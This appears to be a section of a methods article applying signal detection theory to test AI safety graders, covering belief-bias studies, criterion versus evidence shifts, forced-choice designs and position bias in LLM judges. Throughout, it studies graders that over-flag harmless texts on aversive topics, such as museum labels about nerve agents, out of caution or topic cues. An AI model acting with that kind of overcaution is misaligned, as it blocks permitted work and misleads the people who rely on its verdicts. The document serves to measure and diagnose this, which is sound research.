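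Rotello and Heit (2014) give the acceptance rates from two of these experiments in *The neural correlates of belief bias*. In the belief experiment, participants accepted valid conclusions at a rate of H = .86 and invalid ones at F = .61 when the conclusions were believable. When the conclusions were unbelievable, the rates were .68 and .32. The interaction index is therefore .11, but d′ is 0.80 for believable conclusions and 0.94 for unbelievable ones, so most of the apparent difference in reasoning disappears. A threshold shift alone could explain the rest if the ROC curve had a slope of 0.82 in z units.

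The other experiment used abstract arguments, with nothing to believe or disbelieve. The experimenters told one group that 85% of the arguments were valid and another group that 15% were, though half were valid in both groups. The first group accepted .79 of the valid arguments and .67 of the invalid ones, and the second group accepted .55 and .31. H − F is .12 in the first group and .24 in the second, so the interaction index is .12, about the same as in the experiment on belief. The interaction therefore appeared again, although the instruction should affect only people's readiness to say "valid".

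Rotello and Heit found a related mistake in brain-imaging studies that compared accuracy when logic and belief agree (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) with accuracy when they conflict. Researchers had taken a gap between the two as a sign of conflict between two reasoning systems. But with equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, the gap is by algebra just the difference between the overall acceptance rates for believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the experiment on belief, accuracy was 77% when logic and belief agreed and 54% when they conflicted. The same calculation for the abstract arguments, which involved no beliefs, gives 74% and 44%.

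People can make the same mistake when they test graders. If a grader is less accurate on harmless texts about weapons and harmful texts about baby food than on the other two kinds, it labels texts about weapons as harmful more often. The gap in accuracy doesn't show whether the grader is worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones on one topic than on the other.

### Klauer and Kellen's reply

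In 2011 Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied that the argument depended on the wrong kind of data. They argued that simple "valid" or "invalid" answers, which were all that most studies of belief bias had collected, produce a straight ROC line. They preferred a model that Klauer and others had published in 2000, in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses.

In a simple version of this model, the person detects the correct answer with probability D. Otherwise the person guesses, and says "valid" with probability g. Then

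H = D + (1 − D) × g

F = (1 − D) × g

and H − F = D, whatever the value of g. If this model is right, the interaction index measures a real change in reasoning. Applied to Dube's experiment on belief, it gives a D of .36 for unbelievable conclusions and .25 for believable ones, with g rising from .50 to .81. So belief makes people guess "valid" more often and also detect validity less often. The model reproduces all four acceptance rates exactly, but so does a signal detection model with a separate d′ and c for each kind of conclusion. The four rates alone therefore can't show which account is right. (The published model lets D differ between valid and invalid arguments, which changes the slope of the line but keeps it straight.)

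The bent curves from confidence ratings don't settle the matter either, because a person who detects that an argument is valid may still call it only "probably valid", and such variation can bend the curve even when detection is all or nothing. Klauer and Kellen also reported that their model fitted the older yes/no data significantly better than the signal detection model did, and Dube's own data somewhat better. They concluded that belief bias is more than a response bias.

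Dube, Rotello and Heit held their position in their reply, *The belief bias effect is aptly named*. A 2012 paper by Dube and Rotello, *Binary ROCs in perception and recognition memory are curved*, supports their view of yes/no answers in two other fields. Plotting a yes/no curve for reasoning is difficult because the experimenter has to get people to move their thresholds. People usually move them only a little, which leaves the points too close together to show a bend. They may also reason better in some conditions than in others.

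### Choosing between two arguments

Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, avoided the dispute over curves by showing people two syllogisms and asking which was valid. If both conclusions are equally believable, a general readiness to accept believable conclusions does not favour either argument. Any effect of belief on accuracy should then come from reasoning.

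In the first two of their five experiments, people could see both arguments in full, and belief had no detectable effect on their accuracy, which fits the response bias account. In the third, people could see only one set of premises at a time, and they were more accurate when the conclusions were unbelievable. This effect appeared again in the last two experiments, where it depended on people's cognitive ability and on how analytically they tended to think.

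So belief can affect the quality of reasoning, but a small change in presentation can hide this effect, possibly because people who see both arguments compare their forms directly instead of working through each one. If so, the forced-choice task is somewhat different from judging a single argument. A grader that compares two texts might also process them differently from a grader that reads one.

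Confidence ratings had already produced mixed results. In 2013, Trippas, Handley and Verde found in *The SDT model of belief bias* that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. Belief also affected reasoning mainly in people of higher cognitive ability who had unlimited time.

### Believable arguments for one group, unbelievable for another

Most studies mix believable and unbelievable arguments, so the response bias account requires people to change their threshold from one argument to the next. Research on memory suggests that people often don't do this. Klauer and Kellen pointed out that believable conclusions might instead make both valid and invalid arguments seem stronger, while the threshold stays the same.

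Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to decide between these accounts by varying believability between groups. They reasoned that if belief only made arguments seem stronger, a group that saw only believable conclusions would set its threshold to suit them, and the belief effect would disappear. They found that the effect persisted.

| Experiment | Conclusions | H | F | d′ | c |
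|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 38 people judge both | Believable | .83 | .56 | 0.80 | −0.55 |
| | Unbelievable | .71 | .37 | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| Separate groups of 40 and 39 | Believable | .82 | .58 | 0.71 | −0.56 |
| | Unbelievable | .75 | .34 | 1.09 | −0.13 |

Stephens and colleagues fitted a model that treats the yes/no answer and the confidence rating as two steps, with noise added between them. In both experiments, assuming equal discrimination for believable and unbelievable arguments barely changed the fit, but assuming equal thresholds made it much worse. Their conclusion is the title of the journal version, *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019).

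Their evidence against a difference in discrimination depends heavily on the model. With separate groups, the d′ values calculated from the acceptance rates differ by 0.37. A threshold shift alone would produce that difference only if the curve's slope were about 0.4, which is very low.

The reasoning about thresholds also has a gap, because a group can adjust its threshold to believable arguments only if its members have some idea of how strong those arguments usually seem or how many are valid. All participants began with four abstract practice problems. If they set their thresholds during practice and kept them, a separate group would also answer "valid" more often to believable arguments that merely seemed stronger. The result matches the prediction of the response bias account but doesn't rule out the alternative.

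### Twenty-two studies together

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) is the largest analysis. Dube and Kellen, who had been on opposite sides of the earlier dispute, were both co-authors. The paper combines the individual answers of 993 participants from 22 studies with confidence ratings. Its hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the average effects together with the differences between people, syllogisms and studies.

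The average d_a was .62 for believable arguments (95% interval .46 to .78) and .67 for unbelievable ones (.52 to .83), which supports Dube's finding that belief makes little difference to discrimination on average. A Bayes factor of 7.3 also favours the hypothesis that the difference lies within .01 of zero, meaning that the data made that hypothesis about seven times as probable as it was beforehand. However, the intervals are wide enough that an advantage of 0.2 for unbelievable arguments is still plausible.

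Trippas, Kellen and their colleagues reached a different conclusion about the shape of the curve from Dube's earlier work, in which evidence varied by different amounts for valid and invalid arguments. They estimated the ratio of the two standard deviations at 1.06 for believable arguments and 1.09 for unbelievable ones, and both intervals include 1. When they ignored differences between people and between syllogisms, the ratio for unbelievable arguments rose to 1.21 and seemed clearly different from 1.

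They explain this with an example in which half of the valid arguments are easy, with a d′ of 3, and half are hard, with a d′ of 1. Evidence varies equally within each half, but an analyst who combines the two halves gets a standard deviation 1.32 times as large for valid arguments as for invalid ones. Combining people of different ability has the same effect.

To check the curve's shape without confidence ratings, the researchers had people pick out the only valid argument in a set, or the only invalid one. If the curve is symmetrical, the two tasks are equally hard. With sets of two, three and four arguments, people picked the valid one 64%, 43% and 38% of the time, and the invalid one 60%, 43% and 34%. The small differences are consistent with a symmetrical curve.

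With a symmetrical curve, researchers can use ordinary d′ and reanalyse old yes/no data, as long as they allow for differences between people and between arguments. A threshold shift alone would leave d′ unchanged, but the rates from Evans and colleagues give a d′ of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones, so such a shift explains the original experiments less completely. The gap may still be misleading, because each person judged only one or two arguments of each kind. If people's thresholds varied more for believable conclusions, combining their answers would lower d′ more for those conclusions.

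People also differed in a way the average doesn't show. One of the 22 studies gave 182 participants three trick questions. One question was how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The right answer is 100 days, but 5 is tempting. The meta-analysis classified participants as "analytic" if they got at least one question right and "intuitive" if they got none.

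| Group | d′, believable | d′, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic, 111 people | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Intuitive, 71 people | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Analytic people discriminated much better when the conclusion was unbelievable, as the traditional theories predict, but intuitive people showed no such advantage. Three questions measure only roughly how someone thinks, but the earlier rating and forced-choice experiments found similar patterns. The response bias account therefore describes the average fairly well, while the traditional account seems to be partly right about the better reasoners.

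### Consequences for a test of graders

Research on belief bias shows why an experimenter shouldn't judge discrimination by comparing H − F across topics. The grader with equal d′ from the earlier section has an H − F of .62 on both neutral and aversive topics, although its threshold differs between them. If a new prompt makes it readier to say "harmful", lowering c by 0.49 on every topic, H − F becomes .68 on neutral topics and .48 on aversive ones. The grader now seems to discriminate worse on aversive topics, but its d′ is still 1.97 on both.

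Using d′ avoids that error only if the signal detection model fits. People judging syllogisms seem to produce symmetrical ROC curves, but graders may not, so experimenters need to collect graded scores and check the shape of the graders' curves.

The results on complex syllogisms and analytic people also suggest testing easy and hard texts separately and reporting each grader's results. An aversive topic might reduce discrimination in weak graders but make strong ones read more carefully, so an average over both could show no effect. The probit regression described earlier can include text difficulty or the grader's general ability to estimate whether either changes the topic's effect on d′.

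## Does a shifted criterion mean the grader still reads the evidence correctly?

A shifted criterion doesn't show that the grader still reads the evidence correctly. Suppose a grader has a lower criterion c on aversive topics than on other topics, but the same d′. It separates harmful texts from harmless ones equally well on both, but on aversive topics both kinds of text may look more harmful to it than they are. An evidence shift, in which the topic changes how harmful the texts look, produces the same hits and false alarms as a decision shift, in which the topic changes only the threshold.

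### Why the two shifts look the same

On neutral topics, the evidence averages −d′/2 for harmless texts and +d′/2 for harmful ones. Suppose an aversive topic adds δ to the evidence of every text, and the grader's threshold for that topic is k. Then

H = Φ(d′/2 + δ − k)

F = Φ(−d′/2 + δ − k)

and the usual formulas give

z(H) − z(F) = d′

−½[z(H) + z(F)] = k − δ

The measured criterion c is therefore k − δ, and no formula using only H and F can recover k or δ separately. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* (2023) calls k the absolute criterion and c the relative criterion, because c locates the threshold relative to the two groups of texts.

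The grader with equal d′ from the earlier sections has a threshold of +0.49 on neutral topics. Each row of the table gives a possible explanation for its results on aversive topics.

| What the aversive topic changes | δ | k | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the evidence | 0.98 | +0.49 | .93 | .31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Only the threshold | 0 | −0.49 | .93 | .31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
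| Both, by half as much | 0.49 | 0 | .93 | .31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| The evidence, with a higher threshold partly compensating | 1.98 | +1.49 | .93 | .31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |

More texts would make the estimate of c more precise but wouldn't support one row over another. A rating scale doesn't help either, because adding δ to the evidence has the same effect as lowering every step of the scale by δ.

The two shifts are identical only if δ is the same for harmful and harmless texts. If the topic added 0.98 to harmless texts alone, F would rise to .31 while H stayed at .69. A lower threshold could produce that result only if discrimination also got worse.

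### An illusion that changes only c

Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when its tails point outwards than when they point inwards. Their simulated observers judged whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). The tails changed the apparent length by 13%, or about 0.8 cm, and the threshold stayed at 6 cm. Apparent length varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. The formulas give these values, with "long" as the yes answer.

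| Tails | Average apparent lengths | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | 5.8 and 7.8 cm | .93 | .43 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Inward | 4.2 and 6.2 cm | .57 | .07 | 1.67 | +0.67 |

Witt and colleagues simulated ten observers with 1,000 trials each. The illusion affected only what the observers saw, but its effect appeared entirely in the criterion, c. When they repeated the simulation with accurate perception and a shifting threshold, they got similar values.

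Researchers have often taken a change in the criterion, c, as proof that a bias arises in the decision. Witt and colleagues discuss an illusion in which people who see one flash and hear two beeps report two flashes. Earlier studies had compared two beeps with silence, found a lower d′ with the beeps, and concluded that the effect was perceptual. When Witt and colleagues compared two beeps with one, d′ was nearly the same (.73 and .83), but c was very different. The same illusion would then count as a decision bias by the usual reasoning.

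They make an exception for experiments in which the manipulation affects only trials with a signal. They argue that a perceptual bias then changes d′ and that c reflects the decision alone. That isn't quite right for c as defined here, because raising the signal group by δ raises the midpoint by δ/2 and so lowers c by δ/2. The false alarm rate does stay the same. The exception would rarely apply to graders anyway, because a topic such as nerve agents can appear in harmless texts as well as harmful ones.

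Studies of AI models face the same ambiguity. *FearCaut-Qwen* describes the criterion as the amount of evidence the observer requires, and attributes a shift in it to steering the model's affect. If the steering had instead made every building look more damaged to the model, d′ and c would have been the same.

### Misreading, caution or a fair cue?

A grader that flags a museum label about nerve agents might misread the label as containing usable instructions, or it might read the label correctly and flag it to be safe. It might also treat the topic as a cue, which can be rational because texts about nerve agents are harmful more often than texts about gardening.

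Suppose a text has evidence s. Under the equal-variance model, the natural logarithm of how much likelier that evidence is among harmful texts than among harmless ones is d′ × s. If a share p of texts on the topic are harmful, the log-odds that this text is harmful are

d′ × s + ln[p/(1 − p)]

When misses and false alarms cost the same, the grader should flag the text if this sum is above zero, so the earlier formula for the best threshold reduces to

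best c = −(1/d′) × ln[p/(1 − p)]

With a d′ of 1.97, the best threshold is +0.49 if 28% of the texts are harmful and −0.49 if 72% are. The grader in the table would therefore have the best thresholds if those were the true shares on neutral and aversive topics. It would then judge 86% of the texts on aversive topics correctly, compared with 84% if its threshold were at the midpoint. In a crossed test, where half the texts on each topic are harmful, the same threshold lowers its accuracy on aversive topics from 84% to 81%, so a sensible use of the topic would look like a bias.

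However, a prior that suits one collection can be badly wrong for another. If only 1% of the texts in a museum's archive are harmful, the best c is +2.33. A grader that kept c at −0.49 would flag 31% of the harmless texts.

An analyst can add the prior to the evidence or subtract it from the threshold and get the same verdicts. *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models* (2026) makes a similar point about memory experiments, where models can put the effect of context in different places and still produce the same answers.

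### When a moving threshold looks like poor discrimination

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and blame poor discrimination for what is really an unsteady threshold. Suppose the threshold varies from text to text, with variance σ², regardless of whether the text is harmful. The grader says yes when the evidence minus the threshold is above zero. The evidence has a variance of 1, so the difference has a variance of 1 + σ², while the gap between the averages for harmful and harmless texts is still d′. The analyst therefore measures

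observed d′ = d′/√(1 + σ²)

The table shows the effect on a grader with a true d′ of 2 and an average threshold at the midpoint.

| Standard deviation of the threshold (σ) | Observed d′ | Accuracy on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 81% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 67% |

The observed c shrinks towards zero by the same factor. A developer who saw a d′ of 1.41 might look for a more capable model when the problem was the grader's unsteady threshold.

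People's thresholds drift over time. In *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025) simulated observers who were equally good at telling two stimuli apart. The estimated d′ was 1.09 when the criterion was steady and lower when it drifted. A language model with random sampling switched off has no such drift, but its threshold can vary with the topic. The earlier grader had thresholds of +0.49 and −0.49 on two topics, a variance of 0.24. The formula predicts that pooling the two topics lowers d′ from 1.97 to 1.77, close to the 1.76 found earlier.

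Real test sets cover many topics, and a grader may be much more averse to nerve agents than to lock-picking. Pooling topics with such different thresholds would make the measured d′ too low, even if every topic in the set were aversive. Compared with neutral topics, both d′ and c would seem to change, although only the thresholds had moved.

An evidence shift that varies between topics would lower d′ in the same way, and *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* (2012) notes that signal detection theory can't distinguish widely spread evidence from a variable criterion. Vloeberghs and colleagues' method can recover a drifting criterion from as few as 500 trials per person, but it relies on the criterion being similar in neighbouring trials. This isn't the case for a grader that gets texts in mixed order, so the analyst needs the within-topic analysis described earlier, which doesn't remove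 variation within a topic.

### How psychologists have tried to separate the two

Several experiments have tried to separate perceptual bias from decision bias by adding a second measurement that the two should affect differently. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner, 2019) did this by reversing what the answers meant. People saw a striped patch tilted slightly from horizontal and pressed a key to say whether it pointed up or down relative to an imagined point on the right. In other trials the point was on the left, so "down" meant the opposite tilt. A person who misperceives the tilt should switch keys when the point moves, while a person who prefers the "down" key should keep pressing it.

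Let δS be the sensory bias and δD the preference for a key. The tilt at which a person gives each answer equally often is δD − δS with the point on the right and −δD − δS with it on the left. Half the difference between these two tilts is δD, and minus half their sum is δS. Of 32 people, 30 had a significant sensory bias and 15 had a significant preference for a key. The sensory biases were about three times as large as the key preferences.

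People might also have preferred to answer "clockwise" whichever key that required, which would look like a sensory bias. Linares and colleagues checked this by asking whether the patch lined up with the imagined point, so that neither answer meant "clockwise". The sensory biases from the two tasks correlated at .81. Reversing the question for a grader raises a similar problem. It can reveal a preference for the word "yes", but not a tendency to flag texts to be safe, because a grader with that tendency will change its word to keep the same verdict.

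The journal eLife rejected the first version of the study by Linares and colleagues, which had six participants and concluded that people have no choice biases in simple tasks. The reviewers objected that a non-significant result from so few trials didn't rule out bias. They also suspected that the complicated task made people deliberate more than usual, and asked why the experiment didn't use forced choice. The researchers replied that standard forced choice can't measure a sensory bias that affects both stimuli equally. They also tested more people, added a second experiment and found decisional biases in about half of the participants. These biases were larger in the second, less demanding experiment, which supports the reviewers' suspicion about deliberation.

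Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) used a more direct method in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*. People saw a line and then either said whether it was longer than a reference line or adjusted another line to match its length. They learned which task to do only after the line had disappeared. The researchers tried to bias people towards "long" or "short" with Müller-Lyer arrowheads, unequal numbers of long and short lines, or unequal penalties for mistakes. The table gives the effects in standardised units (Cohen's d).

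| Source of bias | Effect on c | Effect on reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Arrowheads | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Unequal numbers | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Unequal penalties | 1.08 | −0.12 |

All three manipulations shifted c, but only the arrowheads clearly changed the length people reproduced. Reproductions can be compared with the line's true length, so they can show whether the evidence itself has shifted. This works here partly because the unequal penalties applied only to the long-or-short decision, so people had no reason to distort their reproductions. A safety-trained grader might be cautious whatever the question, so its caution could also affect its answers on a task like reproduction.

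Reaction times were less conclusive. The illusion produced a different pattern from the other two manipulations, but the patterns overlapped too much to identify the cause of a single bias. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) tested 204 people in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* and found that all three manipulations shifted confidence, so an experimenter can't separate the two shifts just by asking a grader how sure it is. Comparing the sizes of the effects may help, because the illusion affected confidence more than decisions, while the other two manipulations affected decisions more.

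Two biases that cancel out can also leave c unchanged. In *Dynamics of sensory and decisional biases in perceptual decision making*, Gao, Chen and Rahnev (2024) showed people faces in rapid succession, which makes normal faces look grotesque, and asked whether either of the last two had really been altered. At first, people answered "distorted" far more often than in a control condition without the illusion. By the last three of ten blocks, the difference had disappeared, although nobody had told them which answers were right. A separate group rated how distorted the faces looked, and those ratings stayed equally high throughout, so the first group had apparently learned to discount the distortion they saw.

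Training a grader on correct verdicts might have the same effect. Dong, Lengyel and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts*, simulated a learner with a fixed perceptual bias and rewarded it for objectively correct answers. After about 20 sessions of 990 trials, the learner had shifted its criterion enough that the bias no longer showed in its choices. It could change only its criterion, so the simulation doesn't show that a language model would learn this way. But a developer who trains away a grader's false alarms on aversive topics should also test the grader on questions it wasn't trained on.

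### Which tests could settle it for a grader?

The explanations predict different results when the experimenter changes the instructions or the question.

| Test | Misreads the text | Flags it to be safe | Uses the topic as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that misses and false alarms cost the same | Shift in c remains | Shift disappears | Shift remains |
| State that half the texts on every topic are harmful | Shift remains | Shift remains | Shift disappears |
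| Ask how many usable steps the text contains | Count too high | Count correct | Count correct |

The first two tests work only if the grader applies the stated costs and base rates correctly. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, found that the cost ratios implied by the models' choices tracked the ratios in the prompt. But *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker results with open-weight models. Responses both shifted in opposite directions for the two kinds of error and put the cost conditions in the correct order in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording.

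Models can also misuse stated base rates. In *Represented but misread*, models read what share of the texts were written by AI, then judged whether a particular text was. Base models, which had no post-training, shifted their judgments by only 6% to 51% of the amount that full use of the base rate would imply. Post-training turned this underuse into overuse in five of six model families. An experimenter should therefore first check on neutral topics that the grader responds correctly to costs and base rates. Otherwise, a shift that remains after the instruction might only mean that the grader ignored it.

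Token probabilities don't settle the question, because the log-odds computed from them can include a prior as well as the evidence from the text. In the same study, the stated base rate moved a base model's log-odds by nearly the same amount for every text, although the base rate contained no information about any particular text. A topic could shift the log-odds in the same way.

Another approach is to ask for a probability and a decision separately. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) first asks a model how likely something is. In a fresh context with the same evidence, it then states the costs and asks for both a decision and a new probability. The model should act if its probability exceeds

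cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the grader should flag items once their chance of being harmful reaches 20%. A grader that gives a museum label a 5% chance of being harmful and flags it anyway has misapplied that weighting. A grader may instead raise its stated estimate from 5% to 40% when it has to decide. If it gives 40% both times, it may be misreading the label or treating the topic as a sign of harm.

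The experimenter also needs to know the correct probability. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), which studies code review, includes warning cards of known reliability. If a warning appears on 80% of bad code and 20% of good code, and half the code is bad, then code with a warning has an 80% chance of being bad. If only 10% of the code is bad, the chance is 31%. Changing the penalty for a mistake should leave both figures the same. A similar card about nerve agents could show whether the topic changes a grader's probabilities, although reading a card is much easier than judging a real text.

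Asking the grader to count usable steps also gives the experimenter a correct answer to check against, and a count of zero means the same thing on every topic. If a grader correctly counts no usable steps in a museum label but still calls it harmful, it has probably not misread the label. But a cautious grader might exaggerate the count too, so agreement between several tests is more convincing than any single result. The experimenter could also have the grader compare texts on different topics, or measure its internal activations.

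### When the difference matters

A developer who needs only yes/no verdicts may not need to know the cause. If the grader gives graded scores, raising the cut-off on aversive topics by the equivalent of 0.98 standard deviations corrects the false alarms whichever cause applies, as long as the prompt and the kinds of text stay the same.

The cause matters if the developer wants to correct the grader through its instructions. Telling it that false alarms are serious errors could directly correct excessive caution. If the grader misreads the texts, the same instruction could reduce false alarms, but it might also raise the threshold on neutral topics and cause more misses there. A grader that uses the topic as a cue needs to be given the right base rate for the collection.

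An evidence shift also matters when the developer compares scores across topics. Suppose the scores directly reflect the evidence, and the grader's d′ is 1.97. A random harmless text on an aversive topic then scores higher than a random harmful text on a neutral topic 8% of the time with no evidence shift, and 24% of the time with a shift of 0.98. Human reviewers who started with the highest scores would spend more time on harmless texts such as museum labels, and might take longer to reach harmful ones such as the weaning guide that recommends honey.

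## Can forced choices and reversed questions cancel the aversion?

A yes/no verdict depends on how much evidence the grader requires for a yes, and an aversive topic can move that threshold. In a forced choice, the experimenter shows the grader two texts, tells it that exactly one is harmful, and asks which one. The grader only has to compare the texts, so it doesn't need a threshold.

Psychologists have met a similar problem in people. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a finding from the 1950s that people needed a stronger stimulus to report a swear word than a neutral word. People may see swear words less well, or they may wait until they are sure because wrongly reporting one is embarrassing. If they had to choose between two swear words, embarrassment would not favour either answer.

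### From d′ to the share of correct choices

Assume that the grader picks the text with more evidence of harm. The evidence averages +d′/2 for harmful texts and −d′/2 for harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages d′. Each text's evidence has a variance of 1. If the experimenter draws the two texts independently, the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The grader chooses correctly whenever the difference is above zero, so

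accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

With the d′ of 1.97 from the earlier examples, forced-choice accuracy is Φ(1.39), or 92%. The same grader gets at most 84% of yes/no verdicts right on a balanced test, because a pair of texts gives it more information than one text. Multiplying z(forced-choice accuracy) by √2 gives d′.

Forced-choice accuracy also equals the AUC. *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) explains, for pairs of medical images, that this holds whatever the shape of the evidence curves.

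The independence assumption doesn't hold for matched pairs. The two weaning guides share nearly all their wording, so any shared wording that looks alarming raises the evidence of harm for both. If the evidence within pairs has a correlation of .5, the standard deviation of the difference falls from √2 to 1, and accuracy rises from 92% to 98% even though the grader is no better at recognising harm. The calculations below therefore assume that the experimenter pairs texts at random within each topic.

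### Two texts on the same topic

Suppose a topic adds δ to the evidence for every text. In a pair of texts about nerve agents, the average difference is

(d′/2 + δ) − (−d′/2 + δ) = d′

The δ cancels, so accuracy is 92% whatever the size of δ. A preference for calling texts about nerve agents harmful also cancels when both texts are about nerve agents, because it applies equally to both. If a grader chooses less accurately between texts about nerve agents than between texts about gardening, a uniform aversion can't be the reason.

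Same-topic pairs also avoid the loss of d′ from pooling yes/no verdicts across topics. Each topic's shift cancels within its pair, so the analyst can safely combine pairs from forty topics.

However, only effects common to both texts cancel. If the topic added 0.98 to harmless texts and nothing to harmful ones, accuracy would fall to 76%. A grader may also read texts differently when they are side by side than when each is alone, as people seemed to do in the forced-choice experiments on belief bias.

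### One aversive text and one neutral text

Same-topic pairs cancel δ, so they can't show whether it exists. To find out, the experimenter has to pair texts from different topics. The table gives the expected accuracy under each of the two explanations that yes/no verdicts could not distinguish.

| Harmless text | Harmful text | Topic adds 0.98 to the evidence | Only the yes/no threshold moves |
|---|---|---|---|
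| Neutral | Neutral | 92% | 92% |
| Aversive | Aversive | 92% | 92% |
| Aversive | Neutral | 76% | 92% |
| Neutral | Aversive | 98% | 92% |

In the third row, the extra evidence counts against the correct answer, so the average difference shrinks to 1.97 − 0.98 = 0.99 and accuracy is Φ(0.99/√2) = .76. In the fourth row, the extra evidence favours the correct answer, so the difference grows to 1.97 + 0.98 = 2.95 and accuracy is Φ(2.95/√2) = .98. If the topic moves only the yes/no threshold, all four accuracies are equal, because the grader doesn't use that threshold here.

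Let P₁ be the accuracy when the harmful text is the aversive one, and P₂ the accuracy when the harmless text is. Then

d′ = [z(P₁) + z(P₂)]/√2

δ = [z(P₁) − z(P₂)]/√2

With 100 pairs of each kind, the standard error of δ is about 0.2, so a shift of 0.98 would be easy to detect.

The test assumes that no separate preference against aversive texts affects the choice, but caution could be such a preference. The earlier grader's thresholds would be ideal if a miss were 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm on aversive topics, and a false alarm were 2.6 times as bad as a miss on neutral ones. If the grader applied those weights to a forced choice, it would lean towards naming the aversive text, because overlooking a harmful text about nerve agents would be the worse mistake. Its accuracy would be 85% when the neutral text was the harmful one and 96% when the aversive text was, although the topic had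 added nothing to the evidence. A grader that used the topic as a cue to harm would also do so in a forced choice, and its accuracies would be 76% and 98%, exactly as if the evidence had shifted.

Accuracies of 92% on both kinds of mixed pair therefore give good reason to think the topic doesn't shift the evidence, unless two effects happen to cancel. Accuracies of 76% and 98% are less informative, because they could come from misreading, the use of a cue, or a strong enough preference. The instructions about costs and base rates described earlier can help narrow down the cause.

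### The same comparisons with scores

An analyst who already has scores for individual texts can make these comparisons without asking for any choices. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) does this for classifiers that score the toxicity of online comments. The subgroup is the comments that mention a particular identity, such as being gay, and the background is all other comments. "Positive" means toxic. Each of the paper's three measures is an AUC for a different combination of comments. The last column applies them to the grader in the previous table, with aversive topics as the subgroup and a shift of 0.98 in the scores.

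| Measure | Negative texts from | Positive texts from | A low value indicates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | Poor discrimination within the topic | .92 |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Subgroup | Background | Scores too high for harmless texts on the topic | .76 |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | Background | Subgroup | Scores too low for harmful texts on the topic | .98 |

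Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of a classifier on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates, half of them toxic. For sentences containing the word "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of .98, a BPSN AUC of .43 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0. It separated toxic from harmless sentences with that word almost perfectly, but it scored a random harmless sentence with the word above a random toxic sentence without it 57% of the time. The later version, trained with added harmless examples, had a BPSN AUC of .91.

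The two mixed AUCs can miss a shift when harmful and harmless texts are far apart. For "bisexual", the later version had a BPSN AUC of .99, so it rarely scored a harmless sentence with the term above a harmful one without it. But when Borkan and colleagues compared harmless sentences with each other, those with "bisexual" outscored the others about 91% of the time. A forced-choice experiment can make the same comparison by pairing two harmless texts, one aversive and one neutral, and asking which is more harmful. With a shift of 0.98, the grader would pick the aversive text 76% of the time, whatever its d′.

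A language model grader can give different results when it scores texts than when it chooses between them. The grader with the five-point scale discriminated about equally well on both kinds of topic, but its ratings give a BPSN AUC of .69 and a BNSP AUC of .90. The difference could mean that the aversive texts look more harmful to the grader, or that it needs less evidence for each rating on those topics. If the same grader chose about equally well between both kinds of mixed pair, the second explanation would be more likely.

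### Preferences for a position

Forced choice has its own bias, because a grader may favor a text for coming first or second. If the first position adds 0.98 to a text's evidence, the grader is right 98% of the time when the harmful text comes first and 76% when it comes second. An experimenter who always put the aversive text first would mistake this position bias for an effect of topic.

The remedy is to show every pair in both orders. The formulas for P₁ and P₂ then give the position preference in place of δ. The analyst should average the z values for the two orders, not the accuracies. Averaging the accuracies here gives 87%, which converts to a d′ of 1.59, whereas averaging the z values gives 1.97.

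The bias is often large. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping two answers failed to reverse the verdict for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% with a small Llama model. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders. It picked the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 inconsistent pairs and a much weaker preference for the second position.

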